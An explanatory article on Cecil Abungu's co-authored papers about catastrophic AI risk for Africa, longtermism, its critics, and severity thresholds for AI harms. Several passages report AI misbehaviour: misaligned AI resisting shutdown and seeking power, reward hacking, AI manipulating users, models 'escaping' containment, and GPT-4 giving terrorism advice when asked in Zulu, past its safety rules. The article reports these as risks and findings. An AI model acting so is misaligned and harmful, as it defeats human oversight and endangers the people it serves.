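# Cecil Abungu on existential risk, longtermism and Africa

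## Who is Cecil Abungu, and what part does longtermism play in the work?

Cecil Abungu is a Kenyan-trained legal scholar who writes about the governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He is a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge and coordinates the ILINA Program, an organisation in Kenya that prepares young Africans for research on AI safety. He has written most of his work on AI governance with co-authors. They argue that catastrophic risks from AI are a direct concern for Africa and the rest of the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), even though companies elsewhere build the most powerful systems.

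Many people who study such risks hold some form of longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority. Abungu has spent parts of his career at organisations close to that view, and some of his research concerns how African societies have traditionally thought about the distant future. But the policy papers' argument about Africa does not require readers to be longtermists, because the harms the papers describe fall mostly on people who are alive now or soon will be.

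### Career

Abungu has a first law degree from Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's from Harvard Law School, and is a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, according to his current profile there (LawAI, *Cecil Abungu*). He was earlier a fellow at the institute, working, by LawAI's description, on how to govern AI in a way that deals with the core issues behind safety, security and ethical risks alike. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe was his mentor. Abungu has also taught at Strathmore, where in March 2025 he was supervising Gitau's *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations* (2025), a law dissertation on AI safety in African clinical medicine. A Mark Gitau, presumably the same person, was one of Abungu's co-authors a year later.

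Abungu is probably no longer affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival and civilisation. CSER's profile page, *Cecil Abungu*, lists him as a research affiliate, but it still uses the old name of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), the Legal Priorities Project. An older version of his LawAI profile mentions CSER, but the current one does not.

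ILINA has supplied many of the co-authors. Tech Policy Press, in *Gathoni Ireri*, describes it as an AI governance organisation, and the summary on *ilinaprogram.org* covers only AI safety. The program's scope used to be broader, and for 2024 it also invited applicants interested in animal welfare and pandemics. That mixture is typical of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for advanced undergraduates and recent graduates across Anglophone Africa. The grant-maker did not name ILINA, but the fellowship was very likely ILINA or a forerunner. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a 2026 appeal on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects, the program asks for money to pay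 each fellow $12,000 so that more talented Africans can work on existential risk from AI.

There is little evidence of how others see the program. The essay *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People* estimates that at most about ten people do AI safety work in Africa. In a reply, a reader recommends Abungu's team at ILINA for work on Africa's role in the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

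### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

- Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence whether dangerous AI emerges at all. Michelle Malonza, Sumaya Nur Adan and Abungu contributed equally and list their names alphabetically.
- Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, describe six ways in which AI could harm the Global South. Abungu and Marie Victoire Iradukunda are the lead authors, with Duncan Cass-Beggs, Aquila Hassan and Raqda Sayidali.
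- Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, address the new Africa AI Council. Joanna Wiaterek's name comes first and Chinasa Okolo's last, with no statement of who did what.
- Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, make the case for testing AI against African conditions. The other authors are Jean Cheptumo, Sienka Dounia, Mark Gitau, Stephanie Kasaon, Michael Michie, Chinasa Okolo and Jonathan Shock. The lead authors contributed equally, and Abungu is one of two corresponding authors.

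Abungu wrote all of these with co-authors and is not first author on the last two, so any opinion in them belongs to the whole group. The author listings also help to date his affiliations. He still listed CSER in December 2024, but in February 2026 he listed only ILINA and Cambridge.

### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category, covering any risk that could do serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale. Abungu and colleagues took this definition in 2023 from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a standard collection on the subject. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation then recovered. Ireri and colleagues use "existential" more loosely, applying it to a huge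 economic loss for a single country.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Developers train a system to maximise a measurable score, which is only a proxy for what they want. A powerful system may find ways to raise the score that defeat the purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Ireri and colleagues also discuss goal misgeneralisation, in which the intended goal and another goal always coincide during training, the system learns the other one, and the mistake shows only when conditions change.

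"Highly capable AI" is the term Abungu and his co-authors use for the future systems that worry them, and its meaning has shifted. In 2023 Abungu and colleagues borrowed three properties from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk:

1. The system is better than the best humans at high-level tasks.
2. It makes plans and carries them out, using a model of the real world.
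3. It has strategic awareness. Roughly, its model of the world includes what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

In 2024 Abungu and colleagues used a simpler definition of highly capable AI: AI whose cognitive abilities let it perform economically valuable tasks at or above human level. They expected it within five to ten years. They also expected such systems to pursue long-term goals with little or no human intervention, but this was a forecast, not part of the definition.

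The gap between these definitions is bigger than it looks. Imagine software that could do the work of every call centre and accounts office in Nairobi, and that had no strategic awareness whatever. It would fit the 2024 definition fairly well and fail the 2023 one. It could wreck a great many livelihoods without any danger of seizing control from anybody. The earlier definition picks out machines that might cause a catastrophe by their own actions, and the later one also lets in machines that do damage because of how people use them. (The boundaries of the Global South move as well. Singapore is a leading example in 2023, and the 2024 authors exclude it along with China, Hong Kong and Macau.)

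Weak longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is one key moral priority among others, while strong longtermism is the view that far-future effects are the most important consideration in choosing what to do. Both rest on the claims that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people today can predictably affect how their lives go.

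Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that a thousand times as many will live later if humanity survives. In expectation, a policy that lowers the chance of imminent extinction by a tenth of a percentage point then saves 8 million living people (0.001 × 8 billion) and secures the existence of 8 billion future people (0.001 × 8 trillion). For a longtermist, nearly all the policy's value lies in the future lives. Someone who gives future people no weight still has a good reason to support it, because it saves 8 million people alive today in expectation.

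### Traditional African thought on the long-term future

Part of Abungu's research, on traditional African thought about the long-term future, bears directly on longtermism. CSER and the older LawAI profile both list this among his recent subjects, but the current LawAI profile no longer does. The work looks at the outlook of several African communities and their concern for posterity. The public descriptions do not identify the communities or the evidence Abungu used, and they give no conclusion about duties to descendants or how many generations ahead such duties reach. It would therefore be wrong to attribute an argument on any of this to him.

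The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti claimed in the 1960s that traditional African thought has a long past, a present and almost no future. He based this partly on the verb tenses of two Kenyan languages, which he thought reached no more than about two years ahead. If Mbiti was right, longtermism is foreign to much of African tradition. His critics have asked for better evidence, and *Revisiting John Mbiti's Suspicion of Futurity* (2026) looks for it in rites of passage from at least three parts of the continent. In *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, Nyamudo (2026) uses Ubuntu, a moral idea common in sub-Saharan Africa, to defend the worth of people not yet born. Abungu's subject is clearly related, but neither work shows what he found.

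Abungu's work helped persuade at least one reader, an African writer living in Africa who at first rejected longtermism. She thought ordinary sustainability already covered the same ground, found strong longtermism counterintuitive given her surroundings, and doubted that anyone could know which actions would help people so far in the future. She later accepted the weak version, on which the far future is a priority for her but not the key one. She counts Abungu's work among the writings that helped, because it offered perspectives on posterity from other cultures.

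She objects that longtermists speak of "future people" in neutral terms, as if it did not matter who those people will be. By the UN estimates she cites, about nine countries will account for half of the world's population growth to 2050, and eight of them are low- or middle-income. Many future people will therefore inherit weak institutions and entrenched racial and economic inequality. She borrows from discrimination law the point that a rule that treats everyone alike can still leave the disadvantaged worse off. If longtermists secure humanity's survival and assume that the inequalities will disappear on their own, the benefits may go mainly to the descendants of people who are already privileged. She wants longtermists to fund work on structural injustice as well, without doing less work on extinction.

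A reader objected that plenty of people already fight inequality, so a small movement does more good by working on problems that others neglect. She granted that this was a serious problem for her view but thought the number of lives affected might outweigh it. The objection is a good argument about where the next dollar should go, but it does much less to address her worry about who benefits from a future that longtermists have helped secure.

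### What the policy papers need

The policy papers rely strikingly little on those vast future populations. In 2023 Abungu and colleagues described the stakes as serious damage to human wellbeing across the world. They make one large assumption, that the reader finds it plausible that highly capable AI could lead to a global catastrophe, and they cite Carlsmith and others without repeating the case. The paper offers little to a reader who thinks this far-fetched, but anyone who finds it plausible can follow the whole argument even if they care only about people now living.

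The 2024 paper depends even less on the far future. Abungu and colleagues address everyone who cares about people living in Global South countries, and most of the six harms they describe, such as lost livelihoods and deadlier wars, could happen without human extinction. They treat extinction as the most extreme possible result of misalignment. Since they expected highly capable AI within about a decade, even that would mostly affect people alive today. Wiaterek and colleagues mention extinction once, in passing, and base their appeal on African leaders' duty to protect their citizens.

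By 2026 the threshold is lower still. Ireri and colleagues count a risk from frontier AI as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its GDP. They exclude "long-term harms", by which they mean harms that build up slowly, such as 1,000 deaths over a decade, so the exclusion isn't a rejection of longtermism.

One theme in the 2024 paper sounds longtermist. Abungu and colleagues fear that AI could help repressive governments lock in their power, and longtermists worry about lock-in because a regime that never falls harms every later generation. But Abungu and colleagues cite present-day evidence: reports of AI surveillance of journalists and politicians in countries such as Uganda and Zimbabwe, missing data-protection laws, and courts open to corruption. Their concern would still apply if AI propped up a dictatorship for only thirty years.

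Even so, Abungu may well be a longtermist. The grant and ILINA's own fundraising suggest that existential risk is a large part of why the program exists, and a suspicious reader might see the policy papers as a longtermist project presented in more popular terms. Even if that were the motive, it would not affect whether the premises about jobs, wars and weak institutions are true.

In the papers, Abungu and colleagues also treat inequality differently from how the African writer wanted. They see it as a reason why AI would hit the Global South harder, and they expect these countries to be struggling with the same problems for decades. They propose influencing how AI develops, not curing the inequality itself, so her complaint applies to them too, though less sharply because they put the disadvantaged at the centre.

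Without longtermism, it is harder to justify prioritizing extinction risk. If future generations don't count, the harm of extinction is limited to the deaths of some 8 billion people, and a small chance of it has to compete for money and attention with malaria and unemployment. A strong longtermist can appeal to trillions of future lives to justify putting extinction risk first. Abungu and his co-authors, on the premises they have chosen, have to make that case by counting only people alive today.

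## Is existential risk from AI a Western or elite concern?

In December 2022 the economist Wim Naudé argued in *Longtermism*, an opinion article for the South African news site Daily Maverick, that longtermism threatens Africa's development. Naudé works at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and is a visiting professor in Johannesburg. Abungu's work with co-authors amounts to a reply, although they did not write it as one.

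### The charge

Naudé starts by linking longtermism to admirers such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and to Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who gave millions to promote it. He thinks the philosophy lets billionaires pursue what they already wanted, such as space travel and an AI that might one day make them immortal, and call it altruism.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill once wrote, in a passage they later deleted, that in evaluating an action one can often ignore its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, at least at first. Nick Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. For a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ to be worth 10²⁰ lives, there must be about 10⁴⁰ future lives at stake. By that measure, no present-day problem matters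 as much. Naudé fears that such reasoning would lead some people to sacrifice a billion lives now for a trillion later. Even if nobody goes that far, he expects longtermists to divert money from development aid.

He also claims that existential risk is a concern of rich countries and rich elites. He bases this on a growth model that the economists Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon published in 1995. The usual intuition is that an extra dollar matters less to a rich society than to a poor one, so the rich society will give up more growth for a better chance of survival. This is reasonable, but it is deduced from assumptions about preferences rather than from a survey of what people fear.

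A newer version of the charge is that extinction warnings are a form of marketing. In *The extinction pitch*, written for the website Africa Is a Country, Seymour (2026) calls such warnings from AI company staff "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. One of Seymour's examples is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI-driven extinction in the next decade above 10%. Seymour thinks such warnings distract from the damage AI is already doing.

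### Who worries, who is in danger and who pays

Naudé conflates who worries about the danger, whom it would harm and who bears the burden of attending to it, though these can be different people. Scientists in rich countries did much of the early worrying about climate change, but Naudé himself lists it among the problems acutely affecting Africa.

The polling does not fit his picture even of who worries about AI. The World Risk Poll of 2021 asked people whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In Eastern Africa, 51% expected mostly harm and 22% mostly help, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Eastern Africa is not ready to accept artificial intelligence*. In Eastern Asia, 57% expected mostly help and 13% mostly harm. The foundation's full report, *A Digital World*, shows that more people expected harm than help in the other African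 regions too. The question covers everything from lost jobs to killer robots, so the results cannot show that Eastern Africans fear extinction, but they clearly show that wariness of AI in general is not confined to rich countries.

In September 2026, the African technology site TechCabal published *Could AI threaten humanity?*, in which Adoyi (2026) asked eight Africans whether AI could become a threat to humanity, "potentially even to the point of killing us all". Eight interviews are too few to show how common a view is across the continent.

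Other African commentary gives some idea of the range:

- The Citizen's *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026), an editorial in a South African newspaper, warns that rogue AI could bring tragedy through power, transport and food systems unless someone urgently reins it in.
- The journalist Stephen Grootes, in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), had tried not to worry about AI scare stories. He began to reconsider after AI models "escaped" from the closed environments meant to contain them, and he expects the first real threat to creep up on people.
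- Barnard (2026), in *Your AI isn't as smart as it sounds*, a South African AI researcher's advice to businesses, asks for a sharper standard than either doom or hype.
- At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, speakers discussed data extraction, election disinformation and dependence on foreign systems as the risks specific to Africa.

Most of these people are professionals, and Naudé could fairly answer that professionals in Johannesburg are still an elite. He could also point out that Open Philanthropy, which funded Abungu's fellowship, got most of its money from the fortune of a Facebook co-founder. Such funding may well influence which risks young African researchers choose to study, but it doesn't affect whether those risks are real.

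The complaint about cost is harder to dismiss. If donors moved money from clinics to AI research, poor people would lose healthcare even if the danger from AI were real. But Naudé gives no figures showing that this is happening, and a small AI safety budget doesn't have to come out of aid.

### The reply of 2024

In a December 2024 paper, Abungu, Iradukunda, Cass-Beggs, Hassan and Sayidali argue that Global South governments have their own reasons to care how AI develops. They reason that companies in the Global North and China build the most powerful AI, but that its effects will cross borders and be worse in countries with certain long-standing weaknesses.

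The first premise is easy to accept. To support the second, Abungu and colleagues use the example of Myanmar, where less than 1% of people had internet access in 2011 and about 44% by 2020. People gained information and new ways to earn a living, but online platforms were also used to spread hate speech, which worsened ethnic violence. A government also couldn't easily opt out of highly capable AI, because people could get round a block with a virtual private network and the data centres might be abroad.

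The third premise carries most of the weight, and the authors support it by describing six harms.

The first harm is economic. Many Global South countries have grown by selling cheap labour, first in export manufacturing and more recently in online work such as IT services and telemarketing. If AI does the online work for less, foreign companies can stop outsourcing it and automate it at home. Robots may later do the same to factory work. The authors expect these countries' exports to buy fewer imports, even if, as economists would say, a country always has a comparative advantage in something. The productivity gains would go mainly to countries with the infrastructure and skills to use AI. In the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), a contributor named Segun similarly warns that automation could cut short African development built on outsourced technology work.

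Deadlier armed conflict comes next, and gets a fuller treatment below.

The third harm is lasting authoritarian rule. AI agents could watch dissidents around the clock, block what they write, send them threats and produce fake videos to discredit opposition politicians. The authors point out that a dictator normally needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may overthrow him, while a machine that obeys its owner would do neither. Africa is vulnerable because of its recent history of autocracy and because its courts and civil society groups are too weak to resist. By the authors' count, about 25 of 45 African countries had been through one-party or military rule by 1980. They go too far in calling it "infinitely likely" that later rulers will feel emboldened by earlier ones, because many of the same countries have since democratised.

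AI could also manipulate people. A system that knows a lot about its user and talks naturally can come to seem like a friend, and people tend to follow a friend's suggestions. The authors believe people in the Global South are more exposed to this because they trust technology more and have had less schooling.

The fifth harm is cultural. Developers train language models on internet text that over-represents the West, then adjust them using human ratings or a written set of principles, both of which carry the values of the people who produced them. As businesses and governments adopt these models, Western norms could crowd out cultures that are already subordinate. The authors consider the objection that local developers could retrain the models on local data, and reply that this would do little to change a model's philosophical foundations. But they also cite a study that attributes a marked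 shift towards secular values between two OpenAI models to training on human ratings. If later training can move a model's values that far in one direction, it can presumably move them in another.

The last harm is misalignment, which could end in mass death or extinction. A system that has learned the wrong goal may resist being switched off and try to acquire resources and power, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. The authors mention AI systems that win games by exploiting glitches as an early sign. They add that mass death in the Global South would be especially unjust if it came from a technology that others built and profit from most, and that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in many communities there.

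### Could poorer armies get the weapons?

Armed conflict is the clearest test of the third premise, because Africa's weakness in this area is beyond dispute. The continent had around 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017.

Abungu and colleagues expect AI to make wars more likely and worse. A leader who sends machines loses fewer soldiers and so faces less anger at home. Weapons that aim themselves give untrained fighters the abilities of trained ones, and a small group could launch a large drone attack that is hard to trace. Automated systems might also respond to each other's mistakes with strikes before any officer could intervene. Abungu and colleagues also worry that highly capable AI could guide someone without expertise through designing and building a biological weapon.

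The obvious objection is that a militia in eastern Congo has no data centre and no machine-learning engineers. Abungu and colleagues answer that it doesn't need them:

1. Foreign powers supply weapons where they have interests at stake. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates all face accusations of sending drones and other arms to the warring sides in Sudan, and China has reportedly supplied drones to the Congolese government.
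2. Fighters can adapt commercial products or buy from smugglers, as some already do with AI-enabled drones.
3. Costs fall. Highly capable AI may be expensive at first, but so were drones.

This is a good answer for weapons, although one of their examples, Rwanda's reported support for the M23 rebels in Congo, involves troops and is weak evidence about technology. It is less convincing for AI that runs on someone else's servers. An army can keep flying a drone after the supplier loses interest, but a supplier can cut off a remote system at any time. Poorer armies might therefore get the most capable AI only on terms set by a foreign patron. Wars could still get worse, and the patrons could decide how long they last.

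Wider access to advanced AI also helps defenders, including governments protecting towns from insurgents, and the authors do not try to estimate the net effect. They establish that poverty will not keep advanced AI out of African wars, as the objection claimed it would, but how many more people would die is much less certain.

### Are people in the Global South easier to manipulate?

The evidence on trust is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys by Ipsos and the Edelman Trust Institute in which people in developing countries were more positive about AI or technology. They also cite a study that found higher trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Their definition of the Global South excludes China, and South Africa is the only African country of the four. The World Risk Poll found the opposite across Africa. Part of the difference may be that online surveys like Ipsos's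 miss people without internet access. The online samples may still suit their argument, because AI can only manipulate people it reaches, and those people may resemble the online sample more than the general public.

On schooling, the authors give adult literacy rates of 66% in sub-Saharan Africa and 89% worldwide in 2020. They cite the website of a safari company's foundation, which is a strange source, but the figures are probably about right. They then point to research linking more education to less belief in scientific misinformation, and suggest that more educated people could also be less susceptible to manipulation.

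A larger analysis by Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, gives reason for doubt. It pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true. The researchers had predicted that educated people would judge more accurately, but they found no credible effect of education (an estimate of 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.13). Skill in analytical thinking had a strong effect (0.66). Because the statistical model included both factors at once, schooling could still help by improving analytical thinking. We also can't infer much about adults who cannot read from a comparison among Americans.

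The most direct evidence comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to push them towards one side. Others read cards that leaned the same way. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, but in no consistent direction. On health and public policy, Indians were more likely to commit money or agree to a further step such as signing a petition, but less likely to strengthen a belief they already held. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show how much more or less the AI itself influenced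 Indians.

The experiments support the paper's general point that a system's effects in one country are a poor guide to its effects in another, but not the claim that people in poorer countries are easier to manipulate. None of the experiments took place in Africa.

### How the forecast has fared

Much of the 2024 argument depends on highly capable AI arriving roughly when the authors expected, between late 2029 and late 2034.

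Two years on, that looks more likely to be too slow than too fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. By the authors' 2024 standard, the system's work on those projects is already human-level. It still falls short on most projects, and the index does not cover physical work.

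The result matters most for the first harm, because remote work for foreign clients is what the authors feared the Global South would lose. Naudé advised African governments to avoid "the AI hype" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the result also makes that advice look poor. The score is much weaker evidence about misalignment.

### Extinction needs its own argument

Misalignment is the only one of the six harms for which Abungu and colleagues identify no special weakness in the Global South. The other five depend on low wages, existing wars, weak institutions, low trust and poor schooling, or cultures that appear little in the training data, so reducing those weaknesses would reduce the harms. Extinction caused by misaligned AI would kill Kenyans and Norwegians alike, regardless of how good their institutions were.

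Kenyans therefore have exactly as much reason as Norwegians to fear extinction. This shows that the danger itself is not Western, but not that it is likely. The five regional harms don't show that either, since none of them involves extinction. The case for existential risk needs technical evidence that powerful systems will learn bad goals and that people will fail to stop them. The paper devotes three paragraphs to misalignment and relies mostly on other researchers.

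One could try to connect the two cases through a catastrophe short of extinction. If a misaligned AI system wrecked global trade, a country with few hospitals and little money for emergency imports might suffer more than a rich one. The authors don't develop this argument, and the poorer country might instead suffer less, because a village that grows its own food is less exposed to failing computers than a modern city.

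The five regional harms only partly address Naudé's objection, which was to treating existential risk as a priority. He cares a great deal about inequality, and he could accept everything Abungu and colleagues say about jobs, wars and dictators while still seeing extinction as a preoccupation of billionaires. But he would have to give up the idea that African governments can safely leave advanced AI to the people who are excited about it.

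## How are present harms weighed against catastrophic ones?

Officials, researchers and donors in Africa have limited time and money, so work on a possible AI catastrophe could take both away from problems people already have. Batungwanayo and Martin, students at the universities of KwaZulu-Natal and Cape Town, raise this worry in an essay on effective altruism in Africa. They were first attracted to the movement by its work on global health and development, which addresses hardships their own communities know. They found its emphasis on existential risk, especially from AI, hard to explain to African audiences. They fear that concentrating on such risks alone could make poverty and education seem less urgent.

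Unlike Naudé, who dismisses existential risk, they want people to acknowledge it while giving priority to urgent problems. They give no evidence that anyone has lost interest in poverty because of AI, though it is easy to see how that could happen in a small movement. They also describe a practical difficulty at the University of Cape Town: people there tend to expect charity to produce quick, visible results, and nobody can see a catastrophe that was prevented.

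### What African governments worry about

African governments, by contrast, seem to neglect catastrophic harms more than present ones. In their brief of May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues write that AI bias "seems to have received more attention" from African leaders than other AI risks have, and that it is not the only one needing urgent action. They cite no survey for this. They still take bias seriously, and their examples link it to much larger dangers. Language models perform worse and make more false claims in African languages than in English. The shortage of training text that can cause this also makes a model's safety rules easier to get around, and GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu.

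*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) provides better evidence on governments' priorities. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union, and rated how each treated development and risk. Every government presented AI as a way to develop. When governments discussed safety, they concentrated on near-term problems such as disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Governments paid little attention to what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks: AI-enabled power in the hands of a few states or companies, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems with goals that conflict with human welfare.

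The ratings are the pair's own judgement, and public statements may not reflect what ministries do. Still, the imbalance is so large that fear of catastrophe seems unlikely to be crowding out other concerns in African governments. Batungwanayo and Martin were writing about a charitable movement, where the balance may be quite different.

Iluobe and Selvan argue against the view that AI safety is a luxury that can wait until people have clinics and electricity. They reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already here, and that technology companies help to create the supposed trade-off between safety and growth by influencing what governments prioritise. The first reply works well for near-term harms, but governments already discuss those. For structural risks, they have to rely on a less certain claim, that dependence on foreign technology is building up now and will be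 hard to undo. They also think the two kinds of risk reinforce each other, since disinformation weakens the democratic checks that might stop someone from using AI to seize power.

### Why a model can pass its tests and still be unsafe

In their February 2026 paper, Ireri and colleagues give a more practical reason to look at severe risks now. Developers rely on AI safety evaluations, which start from a possible harm and test whether an AI system could cause it. Researchers in rich countries design most of these evaluations. The tests often examine a model's answers without considering the people, institutions and equipment around it, and developers then assume that a result from one society holds in another.

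Healthcare is the paper's main example. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time, and only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have a reliable supply. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization (WHO) says universal health coverage requires. Only about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries. If a model recommends the wrong treatment in a clinic with one nurse and no power for the laboratory equipment, there may be no way to check the recommendation and, unlike in a well-staffed hospital, no second doctor to notice the mistake.

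One could object that African doctors already learn from research done elsewhere. Ireri and colleagues answer that doctors adjust to the patients they see, whereas a model may not adjust without deliberate training and testing. That is fair, but a doctor who uses the model still knows the local patients and can overrule the model.

These figures show that many clinics are fragile, but they don't show that a model has failed in one, and the paper reports no tests of its own. Iluobe and Selvan therefore go too far when they cite it as showing that evaluations do not transfer reliably to Africa. (They also thank Okolo and Shock, two of the paper's authors, for comments, so their support is not entirely independent.) *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It examines a July 2025 joint test of AI agents by government safety institutes,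 in which automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If scoring in Kiswahili is unreliable, a pass in that language is weak evidence that an agent performed well.

Ireri and colleagues divide risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure to explain why the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. The hazard is the source of danger, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is where the two meet, such as the people and systems within reach.

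They illustrate this with the WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere, based on sustained spraying, and succeeded in many regions but not in tropical Africa. The authors treat the hazard as the same across regions. Africa's vulnerability was its weak public health systems, which still had to treat existing patients while money went to eradication. Its exposure was the large area where people faced malaria without good health services. In some places it might have been better to reduce the number of cases than to attempt eradication. (The hazard probably differed too, because Africa's main malaria mosquitoes strongly prefer to bite people and spread the disease unusually well.)

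The framework also offers a partial answer to Batungwanayo and Martin, though its authors don't put it this way. A clinic's lack of electricity is a present harm and also a vulnerability that could turn an AI error into a disaster. Connecting the clinic to a reliable supply would help with both.

### What counts as severe

Under the paper's definition, a harm is a severe AI risk only if it would not have crossed the threshold without frontier AI. The authors borrow this from the "but for" test that lawyers use to decide liability. They set a high bar so that scarce resources go where AI is the main source of danger.

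Read literally, the test has an odd result. Suppose a civil war would kill 5,000 people without AI and 9,000 with it. The war would have crossed the threshold without AI, so the 4,000 extra deaths don't count as a severe AI risk. Counting only the extra deaths would fix this, and seems closer to the test's intended purpose.

The harm must also be sudden, in the sense that it seems discontinuous with what came before. The main threshold for bodily harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people over months, but hundreds within weeks also qualify. Ireri and colleagues chose these numbers by looking at recent African disasters:

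- Attacks in Axum, Ethiopia, killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours in November 2020.
- Boko Haram reportedly killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days.
- The crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election killed at least 3,000 people in five months.
- Burundi's political crisis of 2015 killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year.

The first three would qualify on most estimates, but Burundi's deaths were probably too few and too spread out. The definition the authors finally recommend to other researchers mentions only thousands of people, so it is unclear how much they want to rely on the lower tier.

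These numbers are low by the standards of existential risk, and even compared with deaths from ordinary diseases in Africa. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them in Africa, so an AI disaster that killed 5,000 would match about three days of malaria deaths. Whether to spend money on preventing such a disaster or on bed nets depends on how likely the disaster is and how much the money would reduce the danger. Ireri and colleagues estimate neither. Evaluators can use their threshold to decide which AI risks to test for, but a health minister can't use it to justify moving money from malaria to AI.

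### When is an economic loss a catastrophe?

AI companies have tended to define severe economic harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues compare what a $200 billion loss would do to Kenya and Britain. Kenya would lose roughly 150% of its annual GDP of about $130 billion, and it has only $10 billion in foreign reserves. Britain would lose 6% of its GDP of about $3.6 trillion, and could cover the loss by spending its $175 billion in reserves and borrowing the other $25 billion. The difference in scale is real, although the comparison is crude because it treats the whole loss as if it had to be paid in foreign currency.

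They therefore propose a threshold of 5% of a country's GDP. That is about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy.

The $200 billion loss in the example would also count as severe in Britain, where the 5% threshold is $180 billion. A loss of $50 billion would have been a better illustration, because it is about 38% of Kenya's GDP and 1.4% of Britain's. The proposal's economic threshold depends on the size of a country's economy, but its threshold for deaths is the same everywhere, although 2,000 deaths would be nearly 1% of São Tomé and Príncipe's population and a tiny fraction of Nigeria's.

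The loss that Ireri and colleagues call existential would ruin Kenya but would not amount to human extinction. They imagine an international bailout lasting decades, which would require Kenya to survive and the world economy outside it to keep working. They expect a country to recover from a loss of 5% of GDP. The disasters that meet their threshold matter enormously to the people who live through them, but nearly all would leave humanity's long-term future intact.

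Several of the rules the paper compares have changed. New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. It now uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

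OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework containing its threshold remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic has moved away from numbers. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

| Set by | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic loss | Loss as a share of Kenya's GDP |
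|---|---|---|---|
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of GDP | 5% |
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 150% at $200 billion |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 150% at $200 billion |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number | No number | None |
| California, and New York's final law | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 0.8% |

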